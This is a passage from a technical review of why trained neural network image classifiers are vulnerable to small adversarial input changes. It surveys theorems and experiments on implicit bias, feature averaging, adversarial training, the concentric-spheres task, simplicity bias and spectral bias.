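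Their experiments suggest that the limit comes from the proof rather than from the networks. They trained two-layer networks on randomly labelled random points in d = 100 to 1,000 dimensions, with up to d^1.5 points (about 32,000 at d = 1,000), until the loss fell below 10⁻³⁰. At least 92% of the points then had scores within 10% of the smallest, and a single perturbation much shorter than √d changed the predicted labels of all those points. Varying the number of hidden units from 100 to 8,000 made almost no difference.

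This is good evidence about two-layer networks trained for a very long time on unstructured data, but photographs are far from orthogonal and image classifiers have many layers. The theorem also covers only attacks on the training points, not on new inputs.

### Clusters and new inputs

*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) extended the argument to test data. The inputs come from k clusters with nearly orthogonal centres of length √d, and Gaussian noise of variance σ² is added to every coordinate. Each cluster has one label. A robust network needs only one unit per cluster, with a bias that keeps the unit off for the other clusters. Such a network classifies almost every new input correctly and withstands changes of at least √d/8.

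Once the training set has about k·ln²(d) examples, every stationary point of the margin problem classifies new inputs well, however wide the network is. The implicit bias therefore prevents harmful overfitting. But if each class has a fixed share of the clusters, a change on the order of √(d/k) makes the trained network misclassify almost every new input. The trained network does worse relative to the robust one as the number of clusters grows.

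Near a given input, the robust network responds only to changes towards or away from one cluster centre. The trained network is less robust because it responds to changes along all k centres, as a linear classifier does, which lets an attacker combine k small effects.

Frei and colleagues point out that when the noise is small, a classifier that simply copies the label of the nearest training example withstands input changes on the order of √d. The training data therefore contain enough information for robustness, and the fragility comes from how the network learns.

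The conditions are hard to meet at realistic sizes. With d = 10,000, exactly orthogonal centres and very little noise (σ = 0.01), they allow at most 26 clusters. At that number, √(d/k) is about 20 and the network with one unit per cluster withstands perturbations of size about 50, so the advantage is modest. With σ = 1, even two clusters require inputs with more than 1.4 million coordinates. The theorem establishes that the robust network's advantage grows without limit as k increases, but it can't be used to predict the robustness of a network on an ordinary image dataset.

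### Feature averaging

The margin theorem describes training that continues forever. In *Feature Averaging*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) instead studied gradient descent for a finite number of steps, again on orthogonal clusters. They fixed the output weights, half positive and half negative, and trained the hidden layer from very small random weights.

Early in training, every score is close to zero, so every example has nearly the same influence on the weights. A unit with a positive output weight is pulled equally towards all the positive clusters that activate it. The proof shows that, over a long period of training, all the weights of the positive units stay close to a multiple of

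μ₁ + μ₂ + … (the sum of the positive cluster centres)

while the weights of the negative units stay close to a multiple of the sum of the negative centres. The biases remain small. The network has many hidden units, but it computes almost the same function as a network with one unit per class. Its clean accuracy is nearly 100%, and its accuracy under attacks on the order of √(d/k) is nearly zero.

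This proof needs even more extreme conditions, including an input dimension d of at least order k¹⁰ and at least order k⁷ examples, where k is the number of clusters. If the hidden constants were 1, ten clusters would require 10 billion input coordinates and 10 million examples. Li, Pan and colleagues saw the same averaging in an experiment with ten clusters, 3,072 coordinates and 1,000 examples, after only 100 training steps. They saw it again when they grouped the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two and trained a two-layer network on features from a network pretrained on CIFAR-10.

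They then trained the network with labels that identified each example's cluster, rather than only whether it was positive or negative. They proved that gradient descent now aligns each unit with a single cluster centre. Adding up the predicted probabilities of the positive clusters and subtracting those of the negative ones gives a two-class classifier that withstands input changes on the order of √d. No classifier can do better by more than a constant factor.

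Finer labels alone do not guarantee robustness. Li, Pan and colleagues constructed a network that predicts the clusters with almost zero loss but is as fragile as before, because it adds the sum of all the cluster centres in its class to every unit's weights. Gradient descent avoids that solution because its implicit bias favours robustness when the network is trained on the finer labels.

In a test on images, ResNet18 networks learned to tell even digits from odd ones in MNIST and to separate two groups of CIFAR-10 classes. Networks trained on all ten labels were more accurate under projected gradient descent attacks than networks trained on two. This improvement is evidence that averaging matters beyond the synthetic data. But finer labels alone are not enough to make a network robust, since GoogLeNet distinguishes 1,000 classes and still mistook a panda for a gibbon. Each of those classes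 may contain many clusters that the labels do not separate.

### An activation that avoids averaging

Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, changed the activation instead of the labels. Their polynomial ReLU replaces ReLU(w·x) with

ReLU(w·x)^p / ‖w‖^(p−1)

For an input of length 1, this equals the ordinary ReLU output multiplied by the cosine of the angle between w and x, raised to the power p − 1. A unit therefore responds much less to inputs not closely aligned with w. Setting p = 1 gives the ordinary ReLU.

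Suppose there are 25 positive clusters and 25 negative ones, with orthogonal centres of length 1. A unit whose weight vector has length 1 and points towards the average of the positive centres has a cosine of 0.2 with each. With an ordinary ReLU, its responses to those 25 centres add up to 5, whereas a unit of the same length that points at one centre has a total response of 1. Early training increases this total for the positive units, so it moves them towards the average. With p = 3, each response is cubed, so the unit that points at one centre has the larger total: 1, compared with 25 × 0.2³ = 0.2 for the averaged unit. Units can then increase their total by specialising.

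The activation also makes a specialised network harder to attack. Suppose an attacker adds a change of length r, spread equally over the 25 negative centres, so that its component along each centre is r/5. The responses of the negative units add up to 5r with an ordinary ReLU and no biases, and to 25 × (r/5)³ = r³/5 with p = 3. The network suppresses many small changes before it adds them up, as rounding does in Nakkiran's example.

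Min and Vidal proved that the averaged ReLU classifier fails under input changes slightly larger than 1/√K, where K is the total number of clusters (0.14 for K = 50). The classifier with one direction per cluster and p of at least 2 withstands input changes up to almost √2/2 (0.71), half the distance between two cluster centres. Both results assume the noise is small relative to the number of dimensions.

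In 2024, they conjectured that gradient flow reaches these classifiers. Li, Pan and colleagues proved the conjecture for ordinary ReLUs in a slightly different setting, with fixed output weights. In *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs*, Min and Vidal (2025) then proved that, for Gaussian clusters with orthogonal centres of length 1, gradient flow with a polynomial ReLU finds a classifier with the greatest possible ℓ2 robustness without training on adversarial examples.

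The power p can't be too large. A random weight vector in 1,000 dimensions typically has a cosine of about 0.03 with a given input. At that cosine, the polynomial activation multiplies the unit's ordinary response by about 0.001 when p = 3 and by about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ when p = 10, which leaves almost no gradient to learn from. This is a specific example of the tension Goodfellow and colleagues described, in which the nonlinearity that resists attacks also makes a network harder to train. But the proof shows that moderate nonlinearity can be enough.

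The resulting classifier is not step-like. With p = 3, the score at a cluster centre has a slope of 3 in the direction of that centre and is flat to first order in every other direction. The classifier is robust because an attacker no longer gains by combining many directions.

### When training heads for the right boundary but arrives slowly

Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, studied a case in which the implicit bias and robustness agree. There are only two training points, a negative one at −1 and a positive one at 1, and the network has two hidden units:

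f(x) = ReLU(w₁x + b₁) − ReLU(w₂x + b₂)

The best boundary is at 0, where it is 1 away from each point. Once the loss is below 0.5, gradient flow converges in direction to w₁ = b₁ = b₂ = 0.5 and w₂ = −0.5, which puts the boundary at 0.

Between the two data points, the limiting function is f(x) = x, a straight ramp. Beyond them, the slope drops from 1 to 0.5. The ramp is not evidence that training avoids steps, because the network adds no constant to its output, and without one these two units can't be flat around both points and still classify them correctly.

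Gradient descent with ordinary steps has the same limit but approaches it very slowly. After each unit has become active for only one of the two points, the boundary is at

(b₂ − b₁) / (w₁ − w₂)

The numerator converges to a constant that depends on the starting weights, while the denominator grows only like ln t, where t is the number of steps. The distance from the boundary to its best position therefore shrinks like 1/ln t, except for a set of starting weights with probability zero.

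For example, suppose training starts with w₁ = 2.85, w₂ = −0.25 and no biases, and uses a step size of 0.1. The numerator approaches 1.3. After a million steps the denominator is about 13, so the boundary is at 0.10 and the robustness margin is 0.90. Halving the remaining error would take about 400 billion steps.

Smorodinsky and colleagues call this rate prohibitive, and it is if the goal is to get within 1% of the best margin. In their simulations, about 10% of successful runs had a numerator of at least 1. Those runs would need a denominator of about 100 to get that close, which would take roughly e¹⁰⁰, or 10⁴³, steps. But a margin of 0.90 is close to the best possible margin of 1. Slow convergence of this kind can't explain a network whose margin is a small fraction of what the data allow.

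In the simulations, only 2,368 of 10,000 runs from a standard random start reached a low training loss. The others started with at least one weight of the wrong sign, and the network had only two units, so it had no spare ones to take over. Wider networks have many more chances to start with useful units, so this failure rate doesn't apply to them.

Smorodinsky and colleagues argue that larger networks are unlikely to converge faster, because the same slow dynamics could arise in part of them. They have not proved this. Methods that increase the step size as the loss falls converge faster for linear classifiers, but in a nonlinear network they may overshoot or switch units off permanently.

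### Convergence of adversarial training

The results so far concern ordinary training, which does not reward robustness. Adversarial training alternates between attacking the network and updating its weights. Gao, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks*, proved that this process reaches a low loss for sufficiently wide networks. The loss under the attack used in training comes close to the lowest robust loss available near the starting weights, and that lowest loss is close to zero.

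The width in their proof can grow exponentially. *Over-parameterized Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Plevrakis and colleagues, 2020) proves that polynomial width is enough if the training points are well separated. Both results concern the loss on training examples. They are consistent with Schmidt and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10, where adversarial training fitted the attacked training images but did much worse on attacked test images. With enough width, fitting the training set robustly need not be the obstacle, but robustness on new inputs remains difficult.

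*Feature Purification* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2020) proves a result about new inputs, for data in which each input combines a few features from a large set. Ordinary training gives each hidden unit one main feature, plus tiny amounts of many others. Suppose a unit has a weight of 1 on its main feature and ±0.01 on each of 10,000 others. If an ordinary input contains 20 of those others with random signs, they typically change what the unit receives by about 0.04. An attacker can instead add a change of length 1 aligned with all 10,000 small weights, which changes what the unit receives by 1.

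Allen-Zhu and Li proved that ordinary training leaves the network vulnerable because of such mixtures, and that adversarial training largely removes them. A network trained against only a simple gradient attack withstands every change up to the same size. They also proved that no linear classifier, low-degree polynomial or lazily trained version of the network can be this robust on their data. This is the closest any of these theorems comes to answering Goodfellow and colleagues' question, since gradient training provably finds a robust function that linear models cannot represent. The proof applies to two-layer networks and data designed for the purpose. Allen-Zhu and Li also saw signs of purification in networks trained on CIFAR-10, which the proof does not cover.

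### Implicit bias under attack

Adversarial training still leaves many solutions possible. *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues, 2024) showed that the choice of optimiser or architecture can affect how well an adversarially trained model withstands attacks on new data.

The choice of optimiser can affect how large an attack a linear classifier withstands. In one example, the training data are a positive example whose first coordinate is 1 and whose other 100 coordinates are 0.4, and a negative example that is its mirror image. During training, an attacker changes each coordinate by up to 0.3. By the theorem of Feng and Paudice, gradient descent converges to weights proportional to 0.7 for the first coordinate and 0.1 for each of the others. This classifier withstands ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.44. A method that favours a small ℓ1 norm,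 such as coordinate descent, would put all the weight on the first coordinate and withstand changes of up to 1.

Both classifiers withstand the attacks used in training, so the training loss can approach zero for either one. Training with a larger attack would remove the difference, because at ε = 0.5 the attacker can cancel the 100 weaker coordinates completely, and gradient descent also ends up using only the first coordinate.

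*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves that gradient flow on the last layer approaches the best possible robust classifier for tasks made from Gaussian clusters. In each task, however, the classifier is a weighted sum of the input, so the proof doesn't involve learning a step.

When ordinary logistic regression is trained on separable data with large steps, the loss may rise and fall at first, but it eventually decreases steadily. Feng and Paudice also found that when the steps are large in adversarial training, the loss can keep rising at some steps forever. They also proved that for any number of steps T above a certain minimum, there is a dataset on which the loss at step T is above a fixed constant, whatever constant step size the developer chooses.

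Their dataset has one strong coordinate and 16T⁴ very weak ones, which is 1.6 billion for T = 100. The attack penalty pushes each weak coordinate's weight back towards zero, but a step of fixed size overshoots, so the weight keeps switching sign. Each overshoot is tiny, but together they outweigh the strong coordinate. This result rules out a speed guarantee that covers all datasets. Training still succeeds eventually on any fixed dataset that a linear classifier can separate under attack, with the loss falling roughly like 1/t.

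For neural networks, they measured sharpness, which is the largest curvature of the loss as the weights change. They trained four kinds of network on CIFAR-10, including convolutional networks and a vision transformer, using the full training set at every step. In ordinary training, sharpness usually rises to about 2/η, where η is the step size, and then hovers there. In adversarial training, sharpness rose at first, then oscillated with a downward trend. Small random changes to the images did not have this effect, so the effect depends on the changes being adversarial.

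A two-parameter model reproduces the contrast. Without an attacker, its final sharpness is close to 2/η, where η is the step size (200 for η = 0.01). With an attacker who can change the input by c, it is at most on the order of η + c². Adversarial training can therefore settle in flatter parts of the loss surface, even with large steps. But this flatness describes how the loss responds to the weights, whereas a step-like function is flat with respect to the input, and a network can have either kind of flatness without the other.

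## Experiments on artificial tasks with a known robust solution

When a classifier trained on photographs is fragile, researchers usually can't tell whether a network of that size could have been more robust. On an artificial task, they know a robust solution in advance and can choose a network that can represent it. If training still produces a fragile classifier, the cause must be the data, the loss or the optimiser.

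### Two concentric spheres

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, built a task from two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3. Each input is a random point on one of the spheres, and the classifier has to tell which sphere the point is on. A boundary at radius 1.15 would be 0.15 away from every point.

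They first trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units on 50 million fresh points. It made no mistakes on 20 million random test points. They then searched for errors by moving points along their sphere in the direction that raised the loss. On the inner sphere, the nearest error they found was on average 0.18 away from a random point, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart. In fewer than 100 dimensions, the same search found no errors.

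It is unclear whether this ReLU network could represent a perfect boundary, so Gilmer and colleagues also studied a network that certainly can. Its single hidden layer has 1,000 units that square their inputs, and its output adds up the squares. After a suitable rotation of the axes, the score has the same sign as

α₁z₁² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² − 1

where z is the rotated input and the coefficients α depend on the weights. A positive score means "outer sphere". On the inner sphere the squares of the coordinates add up to 1, so an error requires at least one coefficient above 1. On the outer sphere they add up to 1.69, so an error requires at least one coefficient below 1/1.69, or 0.59. The network is therefore perfect exactly when all 500 coefficients lie between 0.59 and 1.

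Training on 50 million fresh points produced a perfect network. A network trained on a fixed set of one million points was not perfect, although it again made no errors on 20 million test points. According to the paper's text, 325 of its 500 coefficients were outside the permitted range and its estimated error rate was 10⁻²⁰, but a figure caption gives 394 coefficients and an error rate of 10⁻¹¹.

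Errors can be this rare because coefficients that are too high offset those that are too low. Suppose half the coefficients are 1.2 and half are 0.4, so every one is wrong. A random inner point has about half its squared length in each group, so it scores about 0.8 − 1 = −0.2, which is correct. By the normal approximation that Gilmer and colleagues use, this network misclassifies fewer than one point in a trillion. But an attacker can cause an error by moving a typical inner point 0.26 along the sphere, towards the directions with a coefficient of 1.2.

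An attacker who can leave the sphere has to move only 0.105 to reach the boundary. If all the coefficients were 0.8, the network would be perfect, but the attacker would still have to move only 0.118. A badly warped boundary can therefore be almost as robust at typical points as a perfect one. The spheres experiment tests whether the network is perfect, which is a stricter standard than high robust accuracy.

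Gilmer and colleagues also started training from a perfect solution. The average loss on test data kept falling, but after 1,000 steps they could find adversarial examples again. A weak optimiser can't explain this, since training moved away from the perfect solution. The loss measures average confidence, which training can improve while pushing some coefficients out of range.

A network can have a tiny error rate even when it has too few units to represent the perfect solution. In 2,000 dimensions, a quadratic network with 1,000 units leaves at least 1,000 coefficients at zero, so it can't separate the two spheres perfectly. After training, its estimated error rates were still only 10⁻²¹ on the inner sphere and 10⁻⁹ on the outer one.

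### Why rare errors can be close to most points

Gilmer and colleagues proved that, for any classifier, errors on the spheres can't be both common and far from a typical point. Among all regions that cover a given share of the inner sphere, the one furthest on average from a random point is a cap, which is all the points beyond a certain height in one direction. In 500 dimensions, each coordinate of a random point has a standard deviation of only 1/√500, or 0.045, so almost the whole sphere lies close to the equator. A cap that covers 1% of the sphere starts 2.33 standard deviations above the equator, so random points are on average only about 0.10 away from it.

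In general, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n

where μ is the error rate, n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Doubling the distance from 0.10 to 0.21 requires cutting the error rate from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 600,000.

Gilmer and colleagues compared real networks with this limit by training quadratic networks with 1,000 units, ReLU networks with two layers of 1,000 units, and ReLU networks with eight layers of 2,000 units. They trained each on sets of 1,000, 5,000, 10,000 and 100,000 points and on unlimited fresh data, with four random starts for each combination. Whenever errors were common enough to measure, the distance to the nearest error was close to the theoretical maximum. They conclude that on this task the only way to make a network much more robust is to reduce its error rate.

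In 500 dimensions, though, the limit allows an average distance of 0.15 or more when the error rate is below about 1 in 2,500, and the best networks had far lower error rates than that. In 10,000 dimensions, the error rate would have to be below 10⁻⁵⁰ to allow the same distance.

The limit also depends on the shape of the data. A sphere extends equally in every direction, whereas MNIST digits vary much more in some directions than in others. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covers 1% of MNIST and is 6.6 away from the average digit in ℓ2. An ordinary convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors only 1.3 away. That network's fragility therefore doesn't follow from its error rate the way it does on the spheres.

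### Methods that solve the spheres

The quadratic network succeeded because its designers chose an architecture that suits spheres and gave it plenty of data. Other solutions also build in knowledge of the task.

Garg, Sharan and colleagues (2018), in *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features*, use the distances between points to tell the two spheres apart. Two random points are about 1.41 apart if both are on the inner sphere, 1.84 if both are on the outer sphere, and 1.64 if they are on different spheres. Linking any two points less than 1.49 apart therefore connects almost all the inner points to each other and leaves the outer points with no links. They then use eigenvectors of a matrix describing these links to identify which sphere a new input belongs to.

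Garg and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the resulting feature has one value on nearly all of the inner sphere and another on nearly all of the outer sphere. Input changes of up to 0.0375 don't affect it. A simple classifier trained on this feature is step-like in the full sense. But the method relies on a distance threshold calculated from the known radius of the inner sphere, and it finds the feature without gradient descent. The guaranteed robustness radius is also only a quarter of the best possible 0.15.

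Bekasov and Murray (2018), in *Bayesian Adversarial Spheres*, applied logistic regression to the squared coordinates. With a large training set, the model withstood their attacks. With 1,000 training points in 500 dimensions, its error rate was below 10⁻⁵, but an attack still found a point that it misclassified with 99.9% confidence. Penalising large weights did not help.

They then used Bayesian inference, which averages over many plausible sets of weights, and assumed that the weights were likely to be close to a common value. This assumption encodes the symmetry of a sphere. The highest confidence in the wrong class that the attack could find fell to 34%, so it found no errors, and average confidence on ordinary test points stayed at almost 100%. Bayesian inference without the symmetry assumption left a worst case of 56%. A small training set was therefore enough when combined with the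 assumption that all directions were alike, but photographs have no symmetry this simple.

*Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one* (2019) assumes an accurate classifier is already available and converts it into a robust one. On the spheres, its guarantee covers smaller changes than the best possible classifier could withstand.

### A simple feature beside features that need several steps

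On the spheres there is only one useful feature, the distance from the centre. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) tests networks on data with several. In its main dataset, each input has 50 coordinates, any one of which is enough to predict the label. The first is linear, with positive examples between 0.1 and 1 and negative ones between −1 and −0.1. Each of the other 49 is divided into five intervals, called slabs, that alternate between the classes, so a function that uses one of these coordinates has to change sign four times. The most robust classifier would combine all 50 coordinates, because an attacker would then have to change many of them at once.

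To find out which coordinates a network used, Shah and colleagues shuffled a coordinate's values among the test examples so that they no longer matched the labels. Shuffling the linear coordinate reduced performance to chance, while shuffling all 49 slab coordinates had no effect. This held for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks. In further tests on similar data, changing the optimiser or activation function, or adding dropout or weight penalties, made no difference.

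The networks could represent and learn the slabs, since the same networks reached 100% accuracy with the same amount of data when Shah and colleagues removed the linear coordinate. Ordinary training left the slabs unused because the linear coordinate was enough to reduce the loss. A better optimiser for that loss might not change this.

The preference persisted even when it reduced accuracy. In another dataset, the linear coordinate could predict only 95% of labels, while each seven-slab coordinate could predict them all. Shah and colleagues tried 180 combinations of training settings for each network, but the best networks still relied on the linear coordinate and reached about 95% test accuracy. Starting from a network that had already learned the slabs helped, but further training on data with a linear coordinate reduced its reliance on them.

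They also proved a version of the result for a network with one hidden layer, trained on data with one linear coordinate, one three-slab coordinate and many noise coordinates. After a few large training steps, the weights on the linear coordinate are about √d times as large as those on the slab coordinate, where d is the number of coordinates.

### Adversarial training on slabs

Adversarial training can reward the use of a second feature, which ordinary training never does. Shah and colleagues tested this on data with 20 coordinates. Ten had five slabs with small gaps between them, and the other ten had seven slabs with larger gaps. A classifier that used only the five-slab coordinates could withstand ℓ2 changes of up to 0.30, while one that used all 20 could withstand up to 0.62.

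Using only the five-slab coordinates, networks with two hidden layers of 1,000 units reached 100% robust accuracy against attacks of up to 0.25. This is direct evidence that adversarial training can find robust functions with several steps. At 0.30 and above, the networks did no better than guessing, even when Shah and colleagues doubled the width. Networks with 200 units per layer already failed at 0.2.

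Shah and colleagues state that even the narrower networks could represent the best classifier, and that the 6,000 training examples were enough for ordinary training to learn the seven-slab coordinates. They attribute the failures to optimisation. This is one of the clearest cases in which a robust solution exists, the network can represent it and adversarial training does not find it. They describe only one training schedule, so a different one, such as one that gradually strengthens the attack, might still succeed.

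Their experiment with images is weaker evidence. They joined a handwritten 0 to a photograph of a car for one class, and a handwritten 1 to a photograph of a truck for the other. Four standard image networks relied entirely on the digits, although GoogLeNet could reach 95.4% accuracy from the photographs alone. Adversarial training with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.3 raised the robust accuracy of three of them from almost zero to 98–99%, and Shah and colleagues report that they still ignored the photographs. (The paper's table gives accuracies of about 50% with the photographs shuffled, which would mean the opposite. The numbers make sense only if it was the digits that were shuffled.)

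At that limit, however, the photographs could do little to make the classifier more robust. An attack of 0.3 is about ten times the usual size for CIFAR-10 and exceeds the separation between its classes, and robust accuracy was already close to 100%. The result therefore doesn't show that adversarial training would ignore photographs that could improve robustness.

*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) revisits the digit-and-photograph task. It treats a network's top-ranked components as its most important features and reports that networks generally do respond to the photographs. Both findings can be true if a network encodes the photograph internally but its output doesn't depend on it.

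In *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features*, Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2022) found a case where adversarial training made networks use a harder feature. They added a faint pattern to every CIFAR-10 image, using a different pattern for each class and changing each pixel by 0.031. After ordinary training, a network classified these images almost perfectly but did no better than chance on the original photographs, so it had learned only the patterns. Adversarial training with projected gradient descent, at an ℓ∞ limit of 0.024, made the network use both the patterns and the photographs. Training with the fast gradient sign method started the same way but collapsed around the eighth pass through the data, a failure called catastrophic overfitting.

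While the network learned to combine the two sources, the loss also became more strongly curved as a function of the input. In a control experiment, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues removed everything in the photographs that overlapped with the patterns, so that a linear classifier could be robust using the patterns alone. The curvature then stayed low. They infer that networks become more nonlinear when robustness requires combining features.

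Slabs and added patterns make it easy to see which feature a network uses, but natural photographs aren't already divided into features. Morwani, Batra and colleagues point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2023) that earlier demonstrations relied on partly artificial datasets because there was no general definition of a feature. These experiments therefore can't establish how often an ordinary photograph contains a robust feature that training ignores in favour of a simpler, fragile one.

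### A fragile feature beside a parity

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues also constructed a task in which a linear classifier can be accurate but only a highly nonlinear one can be robust. Each input consists of one real number and p random bits. The parity of a hidden set of k of these bits is 0 if they contain an even number of 1s, and 1 otherwise. The position of the real number relative to a threshold ρ depends on both the label and the parity:

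| Parity | Negative examples | Positive examples | Most robust boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ρ − ε to ρ | ρ + 2ε to ρ + 3ε | ρ + ε |
| 1 | ρ − 3ε to ρ − 2ε | ρ to ρ + ε | ρ − ε |

A boundary at ρ classifies every example correctly without using the bits. But half the examples lie within ε of it, so an attacker who can change each coordinate by ε can cause the classifier to misclassify those. A robust classifier has to compute the parity of the bits and move the boundary to ρ + ε or ρ − ε, where it is at least ε away from every example. If ε is below ½, rounding recovers the bits after an attack.

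A ReLU network can represent this solution. Parity alternates between 0 and 1 as the number of 1s in the hidden set increases, so it is a slab feature with k + 1 slabs along a direction that the network has to discover. The main difficulty is finding that direction. Among the examples near ρ, the label equals the parity, but no single bit is correlated with it and no incomplete part of the hidden set helps predict it, so a learner gets no sign that it is making progress. With 20 bits and a hidden set of 10, there are 184,756 possible sets.

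The learning algorithm in the proof avoids this search by treating the examples near ρ as linear equations modulo 2 and solving them with Gaussian elimination, which is fast. The proof therefore shows that an efficient algorithm can learn a robust classifier, but not that gradient descent would find it. It also depends on noiseless labels and exact bits. The construction gives no evidence that photographs contain parities, so it is best seen as an example of how much harder the robust solution can be than the accurate one.

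### Why a hard step gives no gradient

Slabs and parities are hard for gradient descent because it has to find where the steps belong. If the network's own units are hard steps, gradient descent can't start this search, because the gradient of a step is zero wherever it is defined.

Suppose a unit computes z = w·x and outputs u(z), where u is a hard step. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss with respect to w is

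(∂L/∂u) · u′(z) · x

The slope u′(z) is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it is undefined, so gradient descent never changes w or any earlier weight that affects the output only through such units. The loss does depend on w, but on a finite training set it changes only in jumps, as the error rate does.

Replacing the step with a steep ramp restores a gradient, but only for inputs that land on the ramp. Suppose z is normally distributed across examples, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the ramp rises from 0 to 1 between z = −1 and z = 1, 68% of examples land on it, each with a slope of 0.5. If it rises between z = −0.01 and z = 0.01, only 0.8% land on it, each with a slope of 50. The average slope is similar in the two cases (0.34 and 0.40), but with the narrow ramp it comes from very few examples. About two thirds of random batches of 50 examples then have none on the ramp,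 and the unit learns nothing from those batches.

Training can get around this problem by keeping the hard step when computing the output and using a substitute slope when computing the gradient. *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence* (2018) trained a network with 1-bit weights and 2-bit activations on a two-dimensional version of the spheres task, leaving out two opposite quarters of each circle. The network's boundary stayed round where data were missing, while an ordinary network's boundary flattened out. The evidence is a single picture in two dimensions, where training on complete circles is easy anyway.

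Hard steps have zero gradient whatever the data, including photographs. But a robust classifier doesn't need hard steps, because a ramp that fits into the gap between the classes is enough.

### Why training learns sharp changes late

Even when every unit has a usable slope, gradient descent tends to learn gradual changes before sharp ones. Researchers call this frequency bias or spectral bias. Any function can be written as a sum of waves, and a sharp step contains waves of high frequency. A square wave that jumps between −1 and +1 and repeats once per unit of length equals

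(4/π)·[sin(2πx) + sin(6πx)/3 + sin(10πx)/5 + …]

A network has to learn more high frequencies to fit a sharper step. With sharp jumps, the amplitude of the wave at frequency k falls only as 1/k. Replacing each jump with a ramp of width 0.1 reduces the wave at frequency 5 to 64% of its original amplitude and the wave at frequency 9 to 11%.

Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, trained a six-layer ReLU network to fit a sum of ten waves with frequencies of 5, 10 and so on up to 50. It learned the low frequencies first, even when the highest-frequency wave was ten times as large as the lowest. This counts against the simpler explanation in *Binned Spectral Power Loss for Improved Prediction of Chaotic Systems* (2025) that networks learn low frequencies first because these account for most of the error early in training.

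Rahaman and colleagues offer two other reasons. To produce strong high frequencies, a network needs a large Lipschitz constant and therefore large weights, but gradient descent increases weights only gradually. The high-frequency part of the output is also less sensitive to changes in the weights, so each training step corrects it less. In another experiment, small random changes to a trained network's weights damaged the high frequencies much more than the low ones, which suggests that high frequencies depend on many weights being precisely coordinated.

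Very wide two-layer networks take time that grows as k² to learn a wave of frequency k, according to *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* (2019). A frequency of 50 would then take 100 times as long as a frequency of 5. The paper also shows that, for inputs on a circle, such networks can't represent odd frequencies other than 1 if their units have no biases. This is because ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z, so the difference between the network's outputs at x and −x is always a linear function of x. The step that separates one half of a circle from the other consists entirely of odd frequencies, so a two-layer network without biases can't approximate it closely, however long it trains. With biases, the network learns odd frequencies about as fast as even ones.

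Several other things affect the speed. *On the Activation Function Dependence of the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2022) studies the effect of the activation function. Rahaman and colleagues found that high frequencies become easier to learn when the data lie on a surface with a complicated shape. A label that alternates rapidly along a winding curve may change only slowly through the surrounding space. Changing how the input is presented can also make high frequencies easier to learn. The fixed thresholds that Schmidt and colleagues put in front of an MNIST network supply the sharp changes, so the later layers have less to learn.

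Frequency bias delays the learning of sharp functions but does not prevent it, since Rahaman and colleagues' networks eventually fitted the high frequencies too. The bias also affects decision boundaries. *Principal Components Bias in Over-parameterized Linear Models* (2021) trained a small convolutional network on a two-class task and plotted its boundary after 1, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 passes through the data. The boundary was smooth at first and gained finer detail only later.

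These experiments use targets made of known frequencies, but the labels of natural images may not need high frequencies. When Rahaman and colleagues added high-frequency noise to the labels of MNIST digits from two classes, the network fitted the true labels first and the noise later, which suggests that the true labels vary slowly across the digits. The ideal boundary between the spheres is also perfectly smooth, and the networks failed by adding unnecessary warps to it, which slow learning of high frequencies can't explain.

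*Spectral Bias in Practice* (Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs, 2021) measured frequencies in networks trained on real images. On CIFAR-10, changes to training that improved test accuracy tended to produce functions with higher frequencies overall but lower frequencies near the examples of each class. One would expect this pattern if the functions were becoming more step-like, but the changes were chosen for their effect on accuracy on ordinary images, not attacked ones.

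## How linear trained image classifiers are

The proofs about linear classifiers apply to a deep network only as far as its scores are nearly linear around the data. Some evidence from 2014 suggested that the scores of ordinary trained networks are. Later measurements showed much less linearity, and also showed that the most robust networks are the most linear.

### The evidence from 2014

Goodfellow and colleagues reasoned that if networks are nearly linear, an attack designed for linear classifiers should also fool them. They tested this on a maxout network, in which each unit outputs the largest of several weighted sums. One step of this attack, the fast gradient sign method, with ε = 0.25 made the network misclassify 89.4% of MNIST test digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers.

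They also moved a single handwritten 4 along the attack direction and plotted the scores of all ten classes. The scores followed straight segments, and the wrong answers stayed the same over a wide range of ε. This counts against an earlier idea that adversarial examples lie in tiny pockets scattered through the input space. The plot is weaker evidence of linearity, because a maxout network is piecewise linear by construction and the plot adds only that the pieces looked long for one image.

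A third test compared the models' mistakes. If a deep network resembles a linear classifier trained on the same data, the two should make similar errors. The test used softmax regression, which extends logistic regression to more than two classes, as the linear classifier. On attacked digits that both models misclassified, softmax regression chose the same wrong class as the maxout network 84.6% of the time. A radial basis network did so only 54.3% of the time.

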